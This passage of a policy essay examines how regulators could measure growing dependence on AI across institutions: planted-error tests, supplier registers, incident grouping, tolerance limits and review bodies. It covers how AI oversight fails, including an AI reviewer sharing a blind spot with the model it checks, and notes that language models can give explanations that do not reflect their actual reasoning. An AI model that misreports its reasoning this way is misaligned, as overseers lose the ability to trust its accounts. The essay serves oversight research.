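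This kind of formula also assumes people know how to use their options. It would give a high score to someone holding a remote control for the universe, but as the post observes, that person isn't particularly empowered unless they know what the buttons do.

The post also lists self-report, which is easy to collect but has the same weakness as the chatbot ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study, where users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average scores. Another reply to the post asks whether the characters in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who have no power over the machines that run their society, are empowered people or pets. Asking the characters whether they are content would not answer that, because they could be content either way.

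The most practical test is to plant errors. An inspector adds 50 wrong recommendations to an official's queue and withdraws them before they affect anyone. If the official catches 45, her approval is a real check on the AI system, but if she catches five, it is little more than a formality, even if the office reports that a person approves every decision.

A third reply is that this test will mostly cover the mistakes its designers expect. The test also misses failures by the organisation around the official. Managers may not act on a correct warning for fear of legal liability, or may act too slowly. An inspector could cover part of this gap by recording how long the office takes to correct the underlying fault after somebody flags it.

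### A common register of suppliers

Planted errors test one office at a time. Somebody has to combine the offices' records to see how many depend on the same supplier, and European finance has the most developed scheme for doing this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm keeps a register of its contracts for computing services. National authorities send the registers every year to the EU's three financial supervisors, under common rules on quality checks, confidentiality and access. As Shelby explains, DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service the same way it treats any other technology.

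The supervisors used the registers to identify the suppliers the whole sector could least do without. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. The suppliers could respond before the final decision. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical providers, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can now inspect these companies and demand information from them.

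No bank could have drawn up that list from its own contracts, so the register is the clearest working example of how local reports can reveal dependence across a sector.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme, but the officials gave no timetable. Part of the difficulty for firms is that they may depend on a model they bought inside another company's software, without having a contract with the model's developer.

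A list of contracts also leaves out what firms do with the systems. One bank may use a model to draft letters while another uses the same model to refuse loans. A hospital or benefits office that relies on the same model doesn't appear in a financial register.

Shelby proposes more informative entries, in which a firm records how important each AI system is to a service and puts it in one of three classes. The system is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another within acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if the firm could carry on in a reduced form, for instance by hand, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. Staff count as a fallback only if they are still there, still know how to do the work, and practise it often enough.

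He gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The system is degradable while the firm keeps a contact centre that could take over. If the firm cuts the contact centre to save money, the system becomes irreducible, although the contract with the supplier is the same. A register that recorded only contracts would show no change.

### Grouping incidents that share a cause

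DORA also requires firms to report major incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires a firm to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms check for such patterns every month, though the smallest firms are exempt.

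Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly blocks payments for 6% of customers in March and for a different 6% in May, and newspapers cover both episodes. An incident in a critical service generally counts as major if it crosses two thresholds. Each episode alone crosses only the threshold for press coverage. Together they affect 12% of customers, which also crosses the 10% threshold for customers affected, so the bank must report them.

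Now suppose the fault comes from a supplier's update and hits 40 banks once each, and every bank has a million customers. The update has affected 2.4 million people, but no bank has had a second incident to combine with the first, so none has to report. The rule combines incidents only within a firm because, the Commission says, repeated incidents can reveal weaknesses in that firm's risk management. A similar EU rule outside finance, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), also requires that the combined financial loss be large enough.

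Supervisors could group incidents across firms themselves if they had the details. But firms report these recurring small incidents in aggregate, which makes it harder to match one bank's failures with another's.

The first year of reports shows that such data can be useful but rough. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and 29% of them began with a failure at a supplier or other third party. Many small banks share the same infrastructure, so one fault can produce dozens of reports. In February, a storage failure stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours and caused a peak in reports. The April power cut in Spain and Portugal caused another.

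If one fault leads to 40 reports, counting reports gives 40 incidents and counting causes gives one. An analyst looking for dependence on shared systems needs both counts, because the first measures how far the fault spread and the second measures how often faults occur. The supervisors plan to link the incident reports to the register of contracts, which should help them trace incidents at many firms to one critical supplier.

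Firms choose from five broad causes: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. None identifies AI. If a supplier changed a model and loan decisions got worse at two banks, one might report a system failure and the other an external event.

The supervisors' checks accepted about 93% of submissions. However, the analysis left out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because the final report had not arrived by the cut-off date. One firm applied the criteria differently from the others for a long period, which inflated its sector's total. Almost 40% of reports gave the cost of the incident as zero, even though staff time spent on an incident should count as a cost. Some firms entered dates in a field meant for sums of money. Agencies would probably have at least as much trouble deciding what counts as an important decision.

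### Limits on measured rates

Incident reports, however well grouped, depend on something going wrong, whereas a tolerance sets a limit on a rate that somebody measures all the time. Banks, for example, monitor their fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set limit. Gomez and colleagues cite this practice and propose three steps for AI, in a fixed order.

AI companies would first have to agree on categories. OpenAI's estimate of users at risk of psychosis or mania and Anthropic's ratings of potentially disempowering conversations overlap but do not measure the same thing. They also have different denominators. A person who has 20 conversations in a week, one of them severe, counts as one affected user out of one, but as one affected conversation out of 20.

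The second step is to replace occasional research papers with continuous measurement, probably combining data from several developers. Regulators can then take the third step, which is to set the limits. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of trigger: a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a fixed period, and a rate that crosses a set level. If regulators set limits without the first two steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

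At the 1,000 agencies, where AI's share of decisions starts at 20% and rises by two points a year, a trigger for sudden jumps would never go off. A trigger for three rises in a row would go off in year three, and a fixed limit of 40% would be reached in year ten. Gomez and colleagues write that the useful signal is an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. Regulators who rely on that signal could miss gradual disempowerment, because a slow rise that affects everybody soon looks normal. They would need a fixed limit or a trigger for sustained rises.

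Limits are also easier to set for fraud because everybody wants less of it. People disagree about whether AI should make 40% or 80% of an agency's decisions, so exceeding a limit on that share could justify a review but would not prove that anything had gone wrong. People may agree more easily on limits for what they should remain able to do. For example, a regulator could call a review if officials caught fewer than 80% of planted errors, or if a quarter of agencies failed to do a day's work without AI.

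Tolerances can also catch the silent degradation that Shelby describes, which causes no outage to report. A lender could regularly run test cases with known answers through its model and decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

Someone must also defend the limit. If reviewers raise it by ten percentage points after each breach, the 1,000 agencies will pass 40%, 50% and 60% with no consequence beyond a review each time.

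### Samples and national indicators

Independent inspectors can measure some things without relying on what agencies choose to report. Suppose they plant 20 errors a year at each of the 1,000 agencies, and the share that officials catch falls from 90% to 88%. That fall would be too small to detect at any single agency, but it would be detectable across all 20,000 tests, provided that the results are independent and the tests stay equally difficult. If the planted errors became harder to spot each year, officials would catch fewer of them even if their skill had not declined.

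Inspectors could also sample people instead of decisions. They might contact 400 people who had tried to get an official decision changed and ask whether they ever reached a person with the power to change it. If 60% had reached such a person one year, and 50% of a new sample had a few years later, the fall would be nearly three times its standard error. The survey could also detect burdens that move from one sector to another.

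Inspectors can't test everything, and some weaknesses are national rather than specific to any one agency. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose three groups of national indicators of how well a society could withstand harm from advanced AI. "Vulnerability" covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, "coping capacity" the means of responding immediately after a shock, and "adaptive capacity" policies that reduce the risk over the longer term.

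Their prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, not the loss of human influence. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how much a country relies on digital services, how many security specialists it has, and how many more it is training. An investigator could adapt these to delegation by asking how much of a public service is handled by AI systems, how many officials could take over immediately, and how many people are learning to do the work.

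When Gandhi and colleagues tried this with public data on Australia, they could identify improvements, such as larger stocks of medical supplies, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough overall, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience. Many of their sources were international rankings, which cannot show a decline that all countries share. Up-to-date figures were often hard to find, and the assessment described a single moment rather than a trend.

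*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents or supply them to others, and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. In this version, a company adds to society's vulnerability as more customers depend on its products. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice and recover from failures, and to adaptive capacity by, for example, encouraging them to keep people involved in decisions. Public documents can show which tools a company offers, but assessing whether customers use them would need data from the customers.

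### An illustration with three institutions

A short form could collect much of this information from units that have little in common. The example below uses invented institutions and figures. Each institution uses an AI system for one kind of decision. The system makes some of these decisions alone, and a staff member approves its recommendation in the rest.

| Question | Hospital | Bank | Benefits office |
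|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 100,000 referrals | 400,000 loans | 500,000 claims |
| AI decides alone | 40,000 | 320,000 | 300,000 |
| A person approves | 60,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Software supplier | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
| Underlying model | Model B | Model A | Model A |
| Cloud company | X | X | X |
| Reserve system | None | Model C | Model C |
| AI's decisions that staff say they could take over each year | 40,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
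| Has the institution rehearsed this? | Yes, successfully | No | No |
| Planted errors that staff caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

The simplest total is the number of cases that AI systems decide alone, which is 660,000 of the million, or 66%. Averaging the three institutions' percentages (40%, 80% and 60%) would give 60%, because it weights the small hospital as heavily as the benefits office. Either method is defensible, but the centre has to use the same one every year.

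Concentration depends on which supplier the analyst looks at. A common measure adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...

where s₁ is the first supplier's share of the AI decisions, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is 1 if a single supplier has the whole market, and close to 0 if there are a great many small ones. For the companies that sold the software, H is 0.45. For the underlying models it is 0.89, because Model A makes 94% of the decisions. For the cloud company it is 1. A register that listed only the direct suppliers would show three unrelated companies.

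The bank and the benefits office have also chosen the same backup, Model C. If Model A failed, they would send Model C up to 620,000 decisions a year. Only Model C's developer could say whether it has enough capacity for both.

The two rows on staff measure dependence. The three institutions say their people could take back 180,000 of the 660,000 decisions, or 27%. Only the hospital has shown that it can, so the proven figure is 40,000, or 6%. The difference is a reason to hold rehearsals, but it isn't evidence that the other two would fail.

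People approve the remaining 340,000 decisions. On average, staff catch 56% of the planted errors, weighting each institution by the number of decisions its staff approve. The benefits office lowers the average because its staff approve the most decisions and catch the smallest share of the errors. An official total that counted all 340,000 as human decisions would be accurate about who approved them but overstate how closely anyone had checked them.

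Repeating the form a year later could distinguish dependence from delegation. Suppose experienced staff leave, so the bank and the benefits office could now take back only 30,000 decisions each, while every other answer stays the same. AI still decides 66% of cases, but the share that people say they could take back has fallen from 27% to 15%. Neither institution would have had any incident to report.

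The form wouldn't show whether the decisions were good, or whether a customer refused by the bank could find another lender. It would also count decisions rather than people, so a claimant who lost her benefits and was then refused a loan would appear as two cases. The interviews with people who tried to change a decision would still be necessary.

### Cost, confidentiality and reluctance to share

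The paperwork would take little staff time. If the form took each of the 1,000 agencies two working days a year, the total would be 2,000 days, or about nine full-time jobs. The main expense would be keeping enough trained people to take over from AI, since saving their wages may have been the reason for adopting it. An agency that can rehearse a takeover only by rehiring half its former staff will have a strong incentive to overstate its fallback capacity. Agencies could also train people to pass the planted-error test and neglect everything it doesn't cover.

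Some of the answers would be sensitive. A list of institutions that could not operate without a particular model would help anyone planning to attack that model. Rivals could also learn about a bank's staffing and suppliers from the form it files. The EU's financial supervisors handle a similar problem by publishing incident data only as anonymous totals, which protects firms but prevents outsiders from checking which failures are related.

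It is less certain whether promises of secrecy persuade companies to share more. *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* (Etienne, 2015) studies "safe spaces", meetings or channels where companies can discuss accidents and near misses with some protection from outsiders. It draws on about 60 interviews in the French and British chemical and oil industries.

Safety managers often wanted to share everything with their peers, but their companies feared that this would damage their reputation, lead to prosecution or weaken their competitive position. A French inspector summed up managers' attitude to publishing more data as "we do not want our plants to be perceived as bedlams". Inspectors at some British meetings had informally agreed not to use what they heard, but one manager had seen an inspector take notes and say he would visit the companies concerned.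 Companies also worried that regulators would mistake a safety meeting for a cartel, and some saw the solution to a safety problem as an advantage over their rivals. A British manager said he would discuss the lessons of an incident, but said "I wouldn't share how this was resolved".

All three fears would apply to AI. A bank might not want customers to know that its staff catch only 70% of planted errors, or regulators to know that it can't meet its own recovery plan. A company that had found a cheap way to keep its staff in practice might not want competitors to know about it.

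Etienne's evidence suggests that secrecy alone does not solve the problem. In the mid-2000s the British safety regulator asked companies to report leaks voluntarily and promised to keep their names from both its inspectors and the public. It later abandoned the scheme and left the task to a trade association. France instead built a public database from reports that companies were legally required to make. The database omits the company's name but gives the location, so a determined reader can usually identify the plant. Companies may check the description before publication. The two collections were similarly detailed.

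A more telling comparison is between two French regions, Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur and Nord-Pas-de-Calais, which had almost the same number of the most hazardous plants. From 1996 to 2001, the database recorded 109 industrial incidents in Provence and 147 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais. From 2002 to 2013, it recorded 739 in Provence and 418 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais. Provence published incidents with the companies' names, and inspectors there kept pressing local industry to report more. The figures can't prove that this pressure caused the increase, because Etienne did not examine economic differences between the regions, and more reports could also mean more accidents. But publishing companies' names did not stop companies in Provence from reporting.

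In both countries, companies shared information unevenly even in closed meetings, and Etienne doubted that such meetings could work for long without committed people to keep them going. He mentions one lasting success, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, and cites earlier research which found that the institute's authority over its members mattered more than its secrecy. A hospital, a bank and a benefits office share no such institute, and no inspector who could keep asking them for better answers.

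## Who could review the evidence across sectors, and would a warning lead to action?

No institution appears to have the job of examining how far people depend on AI across the economy and the state. The closest models are in finance, where governments created bodies after the 2008 crisis to look for dangers that the supervisors of individual banks had missed. These bodies usually get a formal reply when they issue a warning, but the problem isn't always fixed.

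### Bodies that watch a whole financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in January 2011. Its American counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in 2010. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) gained its legal powers in 2013.

| Body | Who decides | Access to data | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | 37 voting members, mostly central bankers | Mainly through its members and the EU's financial supervisors | Warnings, and recommendations that recipients must follow or explain |
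| FSOC | Heads of the US financial regulators and an insurance expert | A research office that can subpoena financial firms | Recommendations to regulators; can place a firm under Federal Reserve supervision |
| FPC | Bank of England officials, the head of the conduct regulator and outside experts | Through the Bank and the regulators | Recommendations, and binding directions on some rules for banks and mortgages |

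None of the three bodies is fully independent. The Treasury Secretary chairs FSOC, so its priorities can change with the president. The FPC has a non-voting member from the UK Treasury. At the ESRB, central bankers vote on warnings about their own countries, but a warning needs only a majority, so no country can block one alone.

The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review of its record by senior insiders, reports that countries nearly always comply with its recommendations, with one exception. It also argues that national authorities act early because they expect a warning if they don't. That may be true, but nobody can count how many warnings early action has prevented.

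In 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries that their housing markets could threaten financial stability. Three years later, it judged that six of them had still not done enough and sent them recommendations. Austria received one in 2021. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, was the only one of the eight that didn't. Some of the countries had probably taken useful steps, and the risks may have grown in the meantime, but in the ESRB's view a warning alone had rarely been enough.

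Even compliance figures can overstate how often countries acted on a recommendation. The ESRB's *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024) gave Germany and Austria the overall grade "fully compliant", although both had acted on only three of the six items assessed. For the other three, they had given a sufficient explanation for not taking the recommended step. Germany, for example, had not limited the size of mortgages relative to the value of homes. This was reasonable, since German house prices were falling by 2023 and the assessors took the economic cycle into account.

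The ESRB has also struggled to get data. In 2016 it recommended that authorities close gaps in their real estate statistics, and nine years later the ESRB (2025) was still assessing whether they had done so. The 2024 review proposed changing the law to give the ESRB immediate, automatic access to detailed data from the EU's financial supervisors. It also set a longer-term goal of simulating how a shock would spread between banks, insurers and investment funds. The ESRB had existed for almost 14 years by then, and tracing such connections was one of the main reasons for creating it.

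Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB, gives a more favourable account of a general warning about financial stability that it issued in September 2022. In *The European Systemic Risk Board's first general warning one year on*, she said the warning had helped policymakers to push through reforms and might help them to resist calls for weaker rules. She was assessing her own institution, and could not observe what policymakers would have done without the warning.

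FSOC's record shows what stronger powers can achieve. In August 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave up on a plan to make money market funds safer. These funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them almost like bank accounts. That November, FSOC proposed recommending reforms under a power that would have forced the SEC to adopt them or explain publicly why not. The SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014, but they did not prevent a rush of withdrawals from some of these funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

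FSOC has had less success using its power over individual firms. It placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision, including the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because FSOC had not considered the costs. By the end of 2018, FSOC had released the other three.

In 2018, Britain's Financial Policy Committee examined whether pension funds and similar investors could meet sudden demands for cash on their borrowing and derivatives. Four years later, a sharp fall in the price of British government bonds caused such demands, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall from becoming self-reinforcing. Although the Committee had examined this risk, the funds were not ready for a shock of that size. The Committee could not give binding orders to the pensions regulator.

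A body that examined human influence would have neither money as a common unit nor such broad agreement on what to prevent.

### A financial warning about AI

The ESRB issued a warning about AI on 7 July 2026. Its members had raised their rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ESRB concluded the most advanced models could find weaknesses in software and carry out whole cyberattacks on their own.

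Other authorities responded. The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the large banks it supervises. The EU's three financial supervisors urged firms to strengthen their defences, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models*. It is too early to tell whether the banks are any safer. Cyberattacks are also an easier subject for a warning than a loss of human influence, because banks already want to prevent them.

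Part of the warning comes closer to the hypothesis. The ESRB's *Warnings*, a summary of its public warnings, notes that most of the leading AI providers are outside the EU, which leaves the EU strategically dependent on them. Dependence here means needing a supplier, and the concern is that Europeans might lose influence to other countries. Moving the same AI systems to European companies would resolve that concern, but it would not help a claimant who could not get an official to overrule one of those systems.

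### What the EU learned from platforms' own assessments

Outside finance, the most relevant precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and health. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must then work with the European Commission to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them.

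This resembles experimentalist oversight, with companies as the local units and the Board as the centre. The Board's first overview, published on 18 November 2025, could show concerns common to many services. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the technology journalist Mark Scott (2025) noted that terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and violent attacks on women remained a danger on almost all platforms. He also pointed to shared concerns about recommender systems, which choose what users see and may promote harmful posts because they attract attention. A list like this keeps the problems that companies have in common, which a comparison with peers would remove.

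The Board could not say which risks were largest or whether they were growing. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) shows one reason by comparing the social media companies' assessments. Snapchat rated severity on a three-point scale, Pinterest on four points, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five, while Google used no scale. The companies also defined severity differently. TikTok considered how many people a risk affected, how far it reached into society, what kind of harm it did and to whom. Google considered only the risk's scope and whether the harm could be put right.

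Pinterest rated the risk from illegal content as medium before its safeguards and low after. Facebook put hate speech in tier 4 of 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after. Nobody can tell from these ratings which service was safer. A central office would have the same trouble comparing 1,000 agencies if each invented its own scale for dependence on AI.

Watolla mainly criticises the Board for summarising when it should have assessed. The Board did not compare the risks in different member states, although the law calls for this. It listed the companies' safeguards without judging whether they worked, and refused to call any of them good practice. Poland's regulator, UKE, announced the overview in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) as presenting a set of "effective" measures, although the Board had not established that they were effective.

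One of Watolla's objections, that the Board covered only risks that had already led to harm, seems mistaken. The Board wrote that it was not presenting "an overview of risks that would have materialised". In the second edition, the same sentence follows a passage on the difference between a risk of harm and actual harm. The Board therefore appears to have left out harms that had already happened. That omission also matters, because without a record of harm it is hard to know whether a risk is getting worse.

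The second edition, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), covers 25 services. It separates the measures that suit marketplaces from those that suit social media, and names more than 30 organisations that sent evidence. The Board also included some risks that the companies had not reported, if several independent experts had confirmed them. But it still did not rank the risks or identify best practices. If 24 of the 25 services reported the same risk two years running, it would be prominent and recurrent in both years, whether the harm had halved or doubled in between.

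The Board expects later editions to improve as researchers gain access to the platforms' data. The Commission can also punish a careless assessment. In May 2026, it found that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site, the first such decision under the Act's rules on risk assessment. The decision shows that a regulator can challenge what a local unit reports about itself, although it came from a separate investigation, not the yearly overview.

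### Who may examine AI

The EU's AI Office supervises the makers of the most powerful models, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk narrows its mandate. Such a risk must be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that this excludes a risk that is about as high in older models, however serious. They also note that a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even if people keep using it in the same way.

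This restriction could exclude much of the delegation that matters to the hypothesis. An agency that processes benefit claims may not need the most advanced model, and may prefer a cheaper one that its staff know. Hacker and colleagues propose dropping the restriction and requiring assessments to cover collective harms. Gradual disempowerment, if it occurred, would meet at least two of their criteria for systemic risk, because it would harm society as a whole and people might be unable to reverse it. But even under a wider definition, model makers would still do the assessments, and they see only part of the evidence.

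*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, makes the same point about the whole supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models. The bank or agency at the other end knows how it uses them, but may not hear about the weaknesses because companies in between keep them confidential. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. A reviewer would therefore need information from both ends of the chain.

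Two international groups cover more subjects but have fewer powers. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts report each year on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. They do not prescribe policy. Their mandate is broad enough to include a loss of human influence, but they cannot require a ministry or company to provide data.

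The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, also reviews existing research. Raymond Douglas, one of the researchers who named gradual disempowerment, helped write the 2026 edition. The report comes closest to the subject because it covers AI's effects on jobs and human autonomy. But it treats autonomy mainly as a matter of individual judgement and reliance on AI, and it has no reports from institutions to combine.

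By early December 2026, members of the U.S. Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the publication Transformer. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

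These proposals focus on models and the companies that make them. A model could pass every safety evaluation, and 1,000 agencies could then hand it most of their decisions because it was reliable. Evaluators inside an AI company might be able to see how many benefit decisions its models were making, and that count would be valuable if they could share it.

### Choosing a reviewer's powers

A government could give the review to one new body or to a network of existing regulators. A single body could require common definitions and follow a claimant from a benefits office to a court. But it would know less about hospitals than a health regulator does, and a mistake in its definitions would affect every sector's figures.

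The ESRB is a network, and its experience suggests that a network needs a strong centre. The 2024 review credits the ESRB's permanent staff with offsetting members' biases towards their own countries. The sector regulators could collect the data on delegation, and a small central office could combine it, run its own tests and publish the results.

The central office would review the state along with other bodies, so it should not report to a minister whose department has automated its decisions. One option is to use national audit offices, such as the UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, which report to the legislature and can examine most government departments. They could start measuring how much those departments delegate to AI without waiting for a new institution, but they would need wider powers to inspect how private banks use AI.

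The choice between advice and binding powers is harder. Advice lets a reviewer raise a new problem without waiting for legislation, but officials can put off acting on it. Schammo (2019) examined this "inaction bias" among national financial authorities in *Inaction in Macro-prudential Supervision*. The drawbacks of tighter rules are immediate and visible, while the crises they prevent are never seen. EU lawmakers gave the ECB binding powers over banks in the countries that share its supervision, so they evidently doubted that advice would always be enough.

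Binding limits on delegation to AI would be more controversial than limits on bank lending, because people disagree about how much delegation is desirable. Hacker and colleagues cite legal scholars who worry that vague rules on systemic risk already leave too many political choices to regulators. This is a reason to divide the powers so that a reviewer could require data and order rehearsals without AI, while elected politicians decided how much delegation to allow.

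A duty to comply or explain falls between advice and compulsion, but explanations can have the same weakness as the hospitals' ambulance contracts. If 700 of the 1,000 agencies declined to keep enough staff to work without AI, and each said it could recruit officials from other agencies in an emergency, every explanation might look acceptable on its own, so the reviewer would have to judge them together.

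### Is detection really the obstacle?

A warning helps only if people act on it, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. Companies that keep close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Limiting AI would also mean giving up some of its benefits, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get around the limits. If only some countries limited AI, the most powerful economies might be those where people had lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", but still think they are worthwhile.

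The public is also aware that AI carries risks. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Public worry would probably have produced more restraint by now if worry alone were enough.

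Knowing about a shared risk may not lead organisations to act on it. In a simple example, ten banks each spend €10 million a year on staff who could take over from their AI systems. Each bank's precaution is worth €2 million a year to every one of the ten, including itself, because a failure at one bank can spread to the others. A bank that cuts these staff saves €10 million and loses €2 million, so it gains €8 million. If all ten cut them, each saves €10 million but loses €20 million, leaving it €10 million worse off. Even if a review body published these figures, each bank would still do better by cutting its own backup staff.

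The banks would all gain from a rule that required each of them to keep the staff. But regulators would need evidence to justify the rule, and the banks would want proof that their rivals were obeying it. Measurement alone is therefore not enough, but it makes coordination less difficult. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because countries reported quantities that others could check, and air measurements later revealed a breach.

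General worry about AI also doesn't show who should do what. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a ban on certain models, better protection for workers or nothing in particular. A finding that officials at 300 named agencies can no longer process claims by hand identifies both a problem and the people responsible for fixing it.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed limit can help. In June 2014 the FPC recommended that British lenders make no more than 15% of new mortgages at or above 4.5 times the borrower's income, and regulators put this into effect within months. Lending was below the limit at the time, and the Committee presented the measure as insurance. Lenders had little to lose immediately, which probably made the limit easier to accept.

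The same approach would be easiest to apply to AI before institutions depended on it. While AI still made 20% of important decisions, the 1,000 agencies could agree with almost no difficulty to hold a review when its share reached 40%. By year 15 the share would be 50%. Returning to 40% would mean finding people to make a tenth of all important decisions, after many of those who knew how had left.

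However, governments can ignore even a precise limit. EU countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national income. When France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area, broke the rule, finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them in November 2003. Everyone could see the figures, but the two governments did not want to face the consequences, and enough others supported them.

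A threshold can also make things worse. The SEC's 2014 reforms allowed certain money market funds to suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors rushed to withdraw from funds approaching that threshold because they feared being locked in. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and suspensions in 2023. Agencies that expected a cap on delegation might similarly rush to automate before it took effect.

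Nobody knows at what point a loss of human influence becomes dangerous, but setting a threshold for review requires less knowledge, because crossing it only obliges someone to examine the evidence. Such a threshold would be most likely to work if it applied equally to competitors and named the official who had to respond. No institution can currently guarantee either condition between rival countries.

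### When the reviewers rely on AI

A review body would face the same temptation to rely on AI as the agencies it examined. Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to approve an AI system's suggestions may stop exercising their own judgement. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-driven government could become too complex for people to review without more AI.

Reviewers could reasonably make some use of AI. Sharma and colleagues, for example, needed a model to rate their 1.5 million conversations. A reviewer who refused such help might miss patterns that only appear in very large datasets.

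But even a small office could read a lot of reports. If 1,000 agencies each sent a ten-page report, one person reading at two minutes a page would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If the agencies began using AI to write 100-page reports, reading them would take around 3,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for two people. The office might then buy an AI system to summarise them. Limiting the length of reports would be a simple way to delay this.

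It also matters which AI system reviews the reports. Suppose 100 reports each contain a serious flaw. In 80 of them the flaw is an ordinary mistake, and in 20 it comes from a blind spot in the model that the agencies used to write their reports. A human reviewer catches 60% of each kind, or 60 flaws. An AI reviewer built on the same model catches 95% of the ordinary mistakes but none of the blind-spot flaws, or 76 in total. An office that judged by the totals would replace the human with the AI, and would then catch none of the 20 flaws that the agencies' own systems were least likely to reveal. If it kept both reviewers and they worked independently, they would catch about 90.

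Asking the AI reviewer to explain its reasoning may not help. Reed and colleagues cite research showing that a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The office would do better to test itself as it tests the agencies. It could plant errors in the reports and have a few people review a random sample without AI each year. At ten minutes each, 1,000 decisions would take one person about a month.

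These checks would matter most in the early years. Suppose a review body starts with a 30% chance each year of recognising a serious loss of human influence. If that chance stays the same, the probability of missing the problem for ten years is under 3%, and it keeps falling after that. But if the chance falls by a fifth each year as the reviewers hand more of the work to AI, it is only 4% by the tenth year, and the probability that they have missed the problem throughout is 23%. Even if they continued indefinitely, they would have a 19% chance of never noticing it.
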